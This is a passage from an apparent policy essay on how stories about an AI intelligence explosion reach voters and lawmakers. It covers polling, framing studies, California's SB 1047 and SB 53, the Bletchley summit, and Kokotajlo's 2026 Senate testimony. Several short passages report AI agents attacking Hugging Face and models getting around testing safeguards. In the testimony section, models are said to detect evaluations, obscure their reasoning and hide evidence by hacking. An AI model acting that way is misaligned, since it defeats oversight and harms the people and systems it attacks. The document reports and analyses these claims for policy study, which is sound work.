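- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

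Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred the individual measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. If people already favour incident reporting, a frightening story can't add much support for it. The story might still make them care more about the issue, but a dial test doesn't measure that.

The dial tests and the MaxDiff ranking conflict less than they seem. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when runaway AI was still hypothetical to almost everyone. The extinction message may have ranked last because it was abstract rather than because it involved death. Repeating the ranking with a message about the attack would help show which explanation is right.

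### Telling people that AI is not conscious

A message can change people's idea of what AI is instead of warning of a different danger. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute looked for ways to explain how AI repeats society's biases. It found that many people see AI as separate from humans and opposed to them, which makes it hard to notice people's role in building and using it.

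In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five short definitions and then answered the same questions again. One of the two most effective definitions described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. The other added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. People were less likely to describe AI as sentient after reading either one, but everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

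Group discussions with 36 people in August 2023 gave similar results. Some participants had believed that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. Hearing that it isn't conscious reassured them, and they began to talk about AI as something people can control. FrameWorks Institute warns that the same message may also lead people to conclude that a machine without feelings must be objective and free of error.

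This reassurance is only partly justified for the intelligence explosion, because a system does not need to be conscious to escape human control. Neither Urban's Turry nor the models that attacked Hugging Face had to feel anything. Another recommended message, that people are involved at every stage of AI development, is becoming less accurate as AI takes over more of the research. It would be better to explain that AI isn't a hostile mind but can still do things its makers did not intend.

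The discussions also complicate the argument about distraction, because participants talked less about AI as an existential threat and more about preventing harm when they heard real examples of biased AI in policing or health care. FrameWorks Institute treats this shift as a success. It suggests that present harms can draw attention away from catastrophe, at least during a conversation, although Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The discussions included only 36 people, so this result is tentative and needs further testing.

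### Can a distrusted person give a convincing warning?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none.

A warning can work even when people distrust the person giving it. People may not trust an executive to handle a dangerous technology but still believe the executive's warning about it, because the admission seems to go against the company's interest. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found a similar pattern in spring 2026. The pollsters recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults, who heard Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning made an impression on many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several said it was contradictory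 to warn about AI while building it.

Some of the messages that people like best come from outside the AI industry. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws, showed American voters five quotations about AI without naming the speakers (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Main point of the quotation | Agreed |
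|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral judgement | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

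Voters in the survey saw every quotation without the speaker's name, and they preferred calls for care to praise for AI. But some quotations were easier to accept than others, and few people will argue against moral judgement. None of the quotations mentioned extinction or an intelligence explosion. The survey also can't show how much the Pope's name would have increased support for a quotation or how much Altman's would have reduced it. To measure that, researchers would have to put different names on the same sentence.

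Trippenbach and colleagues point to respected members of people's own communities as another kind of messenger. Studies of elections since the 1940s have found that people's votes depend heavily on conversations with them. A teacher or pastor might therefore persuade people who ignore both executives and scientists, but none of these surveys tested local speakers.

### The charge that the warnings are hype

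Critics accuse AI executives of using fear to sell their products. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Altman, who runs an AI company himself, called Amodei's warnings "fear-based marketing" after Anthropic announced a model so powerful that the company let only a few selected partners use it. The idea is that a technology that could end the world must also be able to make a great deal of money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that talk of danger appeals to investors because it suggests that only a few companies can build AI safely.

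The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes another version of the charge, arguing that the rules Amodei wants could protect Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when a large company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because researchers had voiced these concerns decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, Krueger acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But Krueger said they are frightened of what they are building and want somebody to stop the race, though they don't expect anyone to.

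Good raised the problem of control in 1965, which supports Krueger's position. This shows that the companies did not invent the idea, but it doesn't explain why their leaders repeat it now. An executive can sincerely believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors.

Fear is also an odd way to sell software. Axios describes it as a scary pitch to consumers, and AI shares fell as the September 2026 warnings spread. Mark Zuckerberg, who would profit as much as anyone from making AI seem powerful, opposed the calls to slow down. The charge about regulation is easier to check, because companies leave a record of the bills they support. A company that warns of extinction and then lobbies to weaken a law on incident reporting gives people good reason to doubt its motives.

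A speaker's motives don't determine whether the danger is real. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that smoking causes cancer, but scientists proved them wrong with evidence about smoking. People can likewise judge claims about an intelligence explosion by the research on it, and by outside checks such as METR's, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

### Why one resignation reached so many people

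The most widely read warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known employee who had worked at Anthropic for four months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation had 142 million views on X within days. Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years.

Quitting a well-paid job makes a warning look sincere and answers the charge of self-interest better than any statement from a chief executive, but it can't fully explain the attention Coxon received. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with others who quit AI companies over safety. Jan Leike, who was much more senior than Coxon, drew 6.1 million views when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days.

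One difference was that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Hubinger did, and so did the safety researcher Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate". The audience had also changed. Lichtenberg notes that opposition to new data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, and kept growing until September. People who were already angry about their electricity bills may have been more receptive to the claim that AI companies were gambling with their lives.

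Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. Early attention from a few large accounts can start the process, and later readers take the crowd's reaction as evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The 142 million views therefore don't mean that Coxon was more credible than Leike, and they don't measure how many people changed their minds.

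### Party loyalty

People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from the politicians they support, but these party cues have had little effect on how risky Americans think AI is. In a July 2026 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI posed at least some risk to society.

Trust in an AI company can differ by party. In the Axios Harris Poll reputation survey (Axios, 2026), OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points. For Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and had angered the Trump administration, the gap was one point. An executive's warning may therefore persuade one party more than the other, depending on the company.

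Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively. The most likely reason is that a Republican is now president. Democrats who fear AI may therefore doubt a campaign's claim that a new federal agency would help.

The two parties also have different complaints about AI. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* says that conservatives worry about political bias in chatbots, while liberals worry about the political connections of Silicon Valley executives. Even on jobs, the best theme in the MaxDiff test, the parties differ. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

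Party affects people's views on AI regulation, and so does whether they think current rules go far enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* found that these views were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI mainly as a risk. If warnings make more people see AI that way, regulation could become a more partisan issue.

### Why AI had not divided voters by 2024

New technologies have often caused political conflict, as when English textile workers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why political parties had not started a similar conflict over AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

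Most participants read one of three short statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions. The balanced one combined the two and called the future uncertain. A control group read nothing. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

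In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these shares.

| Statement | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic and balanced statements both increased demand for government action. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign, and the balanced one made them less willing.

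The gap between intentions and action was even larger. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. This may be partly because the link to Change.org didn't appear until the end of the survey. Even so, the gap is a reason not to rely on intentions, including those that MaxDiff tests are meant to predict.

The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists, and the optimistic one lowered it among pessimists, so their views moved closer together. In the control group, about 36% of those willing to sign a petition chose the balanced one. The balanced statement raised that share by six points. Much of the increase came from people who no longer wanted to sign the optimistic petition, so opinion became less polarised partly because fewer people wanted to sign a petition at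 all.

Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties kept quiet. A party gains little from an extreme position if its statements push voters towards the middle. Nobody knows yet who will benefit from AI and who will lose, so parties can't tell which voters to court. Warnings about jobs also did little more than the other statements to increase support for the usual remedies, such as redistribution.

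The experiment is less informative about the popular story of an intelligence explosion, because all three statements were about the economy. The politician was also fictional, and a real party leader might have divided the same audience with the same words. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no lasting effect on policy views, so a single speech may matter much less than years of repetition.

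Other evidence suggests that parties could still turn AI into a partisan issue. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects in North America tend to follow existing political divisions, and that politicians could easily exploit them. Fear of extinction has also grown among American liberals but not conservatives since 2023. In Battiston and colleagues' data, the statements made opinion more polarised among people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose work was most exposed to AI.

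## How the story reaches lawmakers

Lawmakers may respond to a story because the public cares about it, but they can also hear it directly from the people who write, tell and fund it. By late 2024, Britain had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, and California's legislature had passed a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, although voters had not demanded either and political parties had not made AI a major election issue.

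### Through voters or through elites

The story can reach lawmakers through voters. People hear it and become concerned, AI rises on their list of issues, and politicians act to win their votes. But concerned voters often don't make AI a priority. In The Argument's mid-2026 poll, far more voters thought extinction from AI was likely than put AI among their top two issues, so politicians could ignore the subject with little risk of losing votes.

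The story can reach lawmakers more directly through elites than through public opinion. A minister reads an essay, a senator hears a witness, or a donor pays for staff who know the argument. In 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. This route can work even when the public isn't paying attention, because only a few people have to be convinced. Those people may also draw their own conclusions from the story. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027", and the administration went on to promote faster AI development.

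Agenda-setting determines which problems get attention, not what anyone does about them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, traces the idea to research by McCombs and Shaw, who found that news media play an important part in telling citizens what to think about. It also cites American research suggesting that state legislators respond strongly to public opinion.

The evidence for Congress is more mixed. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Members tended to follow when the public paid more attention to AI in general or to its economic side, but not when people discussed its social and ethical effects.

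About 28% of messages on AI from members of Congress raised ethics, compared with 5% of the public's. Their interest seems to have come from somewhere other than the public, perhaps from experts, campaigners or their own staff. The data are limited because Twitter users differ from voters and a member can post about a problem without acting on it. Schiff also warns that one group's attention can predict another's without causing it, and cites a study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

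Few voters follow complex issues closely, so officials and industry often settle policy among themselves, which political scientists call "board room politics". This can benefit advocates of AI safety rules if they have good access to officials, but it can also benefit companies that oppose the rules, which usually have more money.

### Kingdon's three conditions

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known account of why governments take up some issues and neglect others. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and published the results in a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He concluded that an issue has its best chance when three things coincide:

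1. **A recognised problem.** Officials come to believe that they should do something about a situation, often after a crisis or a striking new statistic.
2. **A ready proposal.** Specialists have already worked out a response that looks affordable and practical.
3. **A political opportunity.** An election, a new leader or a change in the national mood makes action attractive.

Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics coincide. The window may close within months, so advocates often prepare a proposal years in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

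A popular story about an intelligence explosion is mainly useful for convincing lawmakers that runaway AI is a problem. It doesn't provide a legal definition of a dangerous model or identify an agency to inspect one. It may also make political support harder to win if potential allies find it ridiculous.

Congressional attention to catastrophic AI risk can come and go. In 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had led four senators to form the group. At the end of that year a House task force published a 273-page report. The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) found the word "catastrophic" in it only once, in a footnote. The centre was an advocacy group that wanted Congress to concentrate on catastrophe, and counting a word is a crude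 measure, but the contrast is large. At a House hearing in 2025, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, praised his question but complained that members were still preoccupied with beating China.

Officials may discuss an idea without adopting it. *Looking through a policy window* found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at getting American officials to discuss AI's social and ethical effects. But federal policy added these concerns to a traditional strategy of economic growth and competition with other countries.

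Kingdon's account is easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone who looks for an opportunity behind a successful law will find one. It is more useful for explaining why proposals fail and for comparing two similar proposals that had different results.

### An experiment on state legislators

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff directly tested the route through elites. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar.

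Some messages told a story, one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. The control message gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

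Stories raised legislators' engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information raised it by about as much. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, 13 would have responded to a story, and if only 3 had responded to the control message, about 4 would have responded to a story.

The result is evidence against the belief that legislators want only facts on a technical subject, but it doesn't show that stories work better than facts. The control message said very little about AI, so part of the 30% may reflect that legislators prefer an email about a policy issue to one about an organisation. Clicking is a small commitment, and an assistant may have clicked for the legislator. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or supported a bill.

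Among politicians in both parties, messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as those about the economy and world politics. This differs from the Twitter result, where public discussion of ethics had no apparent influence on Congress. This may be because state and federal politicians behave differently, or because a direct message can interest a politician in a subject even when public discussion of it does not.

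Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, so those with the least expertise were also the hardest to reach. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any AI laws.

The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when a legislator might have received few emails about AI. By 2026 AI was widely discussed, and a message about it would have competed with many others. None of the stories that Schiff and Schiff describe involved superintelligence or extinction, so the experiment can't show whether legislators would find a story about those equally engaging.

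Who tells the story may matter too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about drug policy. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender included a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. If the same holds for AI, a former employee who describes quitting an AI company over safety concerns might get more attention than an outside expert who presents the same facts.

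### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers the period that the email experiment missed. It reports a survey of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, and of another 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out about halfway between the two surveys.

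Across both years, 64% of the officials agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. Support rose significantly between the two surveys, and rose more among Republicans, most of whom favoured regulation by 2023. But the officials' expectations of what AI would do did not change significantly. They were already pessimistic in many respects, with 83% expecting more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, and 56% a higher probability of war between great powers.

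Officials seem to have come to want regulation without becoming more frightened. Perhaps ChatGPT made a distant subject feel like part of their job, or they noticed that other politicians had started discussing rules. The extinction statement came out while the second survey was under way and the pause letter about two months before it, so those may also have contributed. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different officials each time and cannot separate these possible causes. They also did not ask about extinction or superintelligence.

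More than half of the officials (54%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions within a few years. Such officials are likely to rely on a proposal that someone else has already written, which gives influence to whoever brings one, whether a safety campaigner or a company lobbyist.

### The Bletchley summit

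Britain's AI summit of November 2023 is a clear example of the story reaching lawmakers through elites. In April that year the investor Ian Hogarth called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. By the end of June Sunak had announced the summit and put Hogarth in charge of a new government taskforce on advanced AI.

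British voters were not the driving force. Even during the summit, few of them thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up.

The summit produced a declaration and some new institutions, but no binding rules. Sunak had said a few days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. In the declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Several governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing such models before and after release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test them. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and companies in Britain give it access to their models voluntarily.

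The story helped make the problem respectable, but other factors also mattered. ChatGPT had made AI a subject that governments wanted to discuss. Britain was looking for an international role after leaving the European Union and had a leading AI company in London. A summit and a research institute were also easy to agree to because they placed few burdens on companies. In Kingdon's terms, the political opportunity favoured a mild proposal. A law requiring permission to train large models would have faced much more resistance.

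### California's two bills

California's legislature went further than the summit and passed a bill with binding safety duties for developers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The Center had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, which proposed no policy.

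Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and critics dismissed the dangers it addressed as science fiction. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, though he didn't call the danger imaginary. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting.

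Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
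| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 and SB 53 are useful to compare because they came from the same state and author and went to the same governor. Both concern catastrophic harm, so the accusation of science fiction can't alone explain why SB 1047 failed. What the bills would make companies do changed most. SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they do about safety, which several already did voluntarily, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits if they did too little.

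The politics had also changed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, so the industry no longer looked united against it. The extinction warnings may have helped put catastrophic risk on California's agenda, but these events better explain why SB 53 became law after the earlier bill was vetoed.

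SB 53 covers part of what Chan and colleagues later asked for. It requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which could include models that do AI research. But it doesn't limit how much research AI may do, and the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Kokotajlo had led the work on "AI 2027", a popular story about AI research that automates itself, so the story reached Congress through one of its authors. The spoken statement, which Kokotajlo (2026) published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, took about five minutes.

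Kokotajlo began with the feedback loop, telling the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and that AI already writes almost all of the code at such companies. He put the chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then be like a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AI systems, he said, and would rely on those systems to explain what was happening.

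The testimony connected this forecast to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about a thousand AI agents took part. Kokotajlo expected automated research to involve groups hundreds of times larger, and gave three reasons why people might not notice if such systems pursued the wrong goals. He said that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, that their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and that they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

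Unlike most popular versions of the story, the testimony ended with two specific proposals, one of which was much greater transparency. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had six days on the premises to do it. Kokotajlo compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to look into one death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The other proposal was to limit how much computing power AI companies use for research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to a share such as 10%. The companies could use the freed computing power, four-fifths of what they now use for research, to serve customers or study safety. Such a limit is easier to picture than a general slowdown, and Kokotajlo proposed judging whether it worked by whether progress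 towards automated research visibly slowed. But an inspector would need to decide what counts as research, and running a model for customers, for example, can also produce data for training the next one.

It is hard to say how much the testimony changed. The chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, was already convinced that Congress should act. Two weeks before the testimony, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley, a Republican, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Committee leaders generally choose witnesses who will make a case they want others to hear, so an invitation to testify is weak evidence of influence.

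The political opportunity to pass AI legislation was missing. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in mid-September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. By early December Congress had adopted neither of Kokotajlo's recommendations. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still pending.

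### The heads of state's call

World leaders responded to the alarm of September 2026 with a much milder text. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, started the initiative. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), appeared on September 21 with signatures from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

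The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

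The text refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems, and to warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. It never mentions recursive self-improvement, superintelligence or extinction. The leaders thus kept the story's loss of control but not its feedback loop. That may have helped them collect signatures, since a government can worry about hacking by AI without accepting a forecast about superintelligence.

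The omission disappointed some campaigners. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. The UN human rights chief had urged this more specific measure, which the leaders had not adopted.

The 2026 text matters partly because its signers were in office and can act on it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly a year earlier, had support from more than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Several things besides the popular story explain the timing of the 2026 text. The Hugging Face attack was recent, company leaders were asking for a slowdown, and the UN Security Council was due to discuss AI on September 23, which gave the signers a deadline and an audience.

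So far the follow-up is voluntary and involves fewer countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts that led to it. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands had signed the declaration when it came out on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The September call had asked for "mandatory" testing, but a company that declines to sign the Paris declaration has no duties under it, and a government that signs still has to pass a law before it can compel anyone.

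### A committee on automated AI research

The next proposal is unusually close to the original idea of an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, called for a joint select committee of the House and Senate on the danger of automated AI research. Its article, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, describes the potential threat as serious and urgent enough to justify decisive action.

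In September, Keith (2026) had already reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a special committee to coordinate AI policy. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further, with plans for a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

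Democrats won back Congress in November, and Newsweek quotes Sanders as saying that AI had been a major campaign issue all over the country. If so, the story had begun to reach lawmakers through voters. But Sanders has long campaigned on AI, and candidates can talk a lot about an issue that decides few votes.

On November 19 Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the Senate's Democrats. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for a Senate select committee on AI and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop Good described. Three days earlier Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, had reported a softer version of his position, that AI may not need "unlimited" self-improvement.

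The letter combines both routes. It opens with young people who can't find a first job, families worried about energy bills and farmers short of water, before turning to experts' warnings of catastrophe. Hickenlooper also argued that a committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. Everyday worries won the votes for the experts' idea of restricting self-improvement.

The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported the next day that Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish safeguards quickly. On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin backed a joint committee of both chambers as a first step. Slotkin (2026) wanted it to have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry, like the committee Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. The committee was still a proposal, and the new Congress would not meet until January.

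Slotkin's precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers. Its members built up expertise that few others in Congress had. They also became enthusiastic promoters of the industry they oversaw, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AI committee could also come to promote the industry it oversees if companies were its main source of information.

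Others prefer an independent commission. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) cites the 9/11 Commission as a model for building agreement quickly. That commission took 20 months to report, and Congress passed the main reforms about five months later. At the same pace, a commission created in January 2027 would lead to a law in early 2029, after the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated.

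Some critics worry about what a committee would produce. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) warns that left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans could unite behind pauses and bans on new data centres, which would hurt American companies and the wider economy. It favours a coalition of moderates from both parties that would fund safety research and speed up the use of AI in medicine and education. A committee could serve either coalition, depending on its members.

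Some of the policy work is ready for lawmakers. Employees of leading AI companies had already asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, and IFP assessed their request and backed some preparatory action. A ban on recursive self-improvement is much less ready, because lawmakers would have to define when ordinary coding help becomes a feedback loop.

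Votes are the other obstacle. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump, who has dismissed the existential risk, could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress can create a committee without the president's signature, so a committee is a more realistic goal for 2027 than the ban it might recommend.

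## How the same story supports both slowing down and racing

The scenario "AI 2027" has two endings. In "Race", AI kills everyone. In "Slowdown", the leading American project slows down to make its AI safe and still finishes ahead of China. The scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, wants companies to use less computing power for AI research. Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, asked in a May 2025 interview whether China would pause if the United States did.

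People can draw such different lessons because the story has two premises, that superintelligence is a decisive prize for whoever builds it first and that it is a danger to everyone. Good's argument already contained both. He described the prize as the "last invention" people would need to make, and he acknowledged the danger by adding the condition that the machine be docile.

The arguments for racing and for slowing down both depend on speed. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, but one is three months ahead. If software capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's is about 1.2 times the follower's (2^(3/12)). If it doubles every month, the same three-month gap makes the leader's eight times the follower's (2^3). A fast explosion therefore makes a small lead more valuable. It also makes mistakes harder to catch, because with monthly doubling, the newest models would be three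 doublings ahead of the one under review by the end of a three-month safety review.

### The race reading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do the work of an AI researcher is plausible by 2027.
2. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
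3. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A lead of a year or two could matter as much as the technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.
4. China could catch up by stealing research secrets and building data centres quickly.
5. The United States must therefore guard its laboratories closely, bring the work under government direction and stay ahead.

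Aschenbrenner took the danger seriously and saw a lead as protection against it, since a country two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety, while one only two months ahead may not dare to. He also doubted that arms control would hold during an intelligence explosion, because a small head start could become decisive, which would tempt each side to break the agreement.

The argument relies heavily on the second and third steps. If the frictions Chan and colleagues describe keep progress steady, a small lead stays small and there is less reason to hurry. Turning better software into military power would also take factories, weapons and time. Aschenbrenner later ran an investment fund focused on AI, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

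Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University had warned about this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought an actual race would encourage developers to neglect safety, and that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing yet. If officials believe a rival is racing, they speed up, and the rival sees this and does the same. Similarly, in the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief helped justify a large American build-up.

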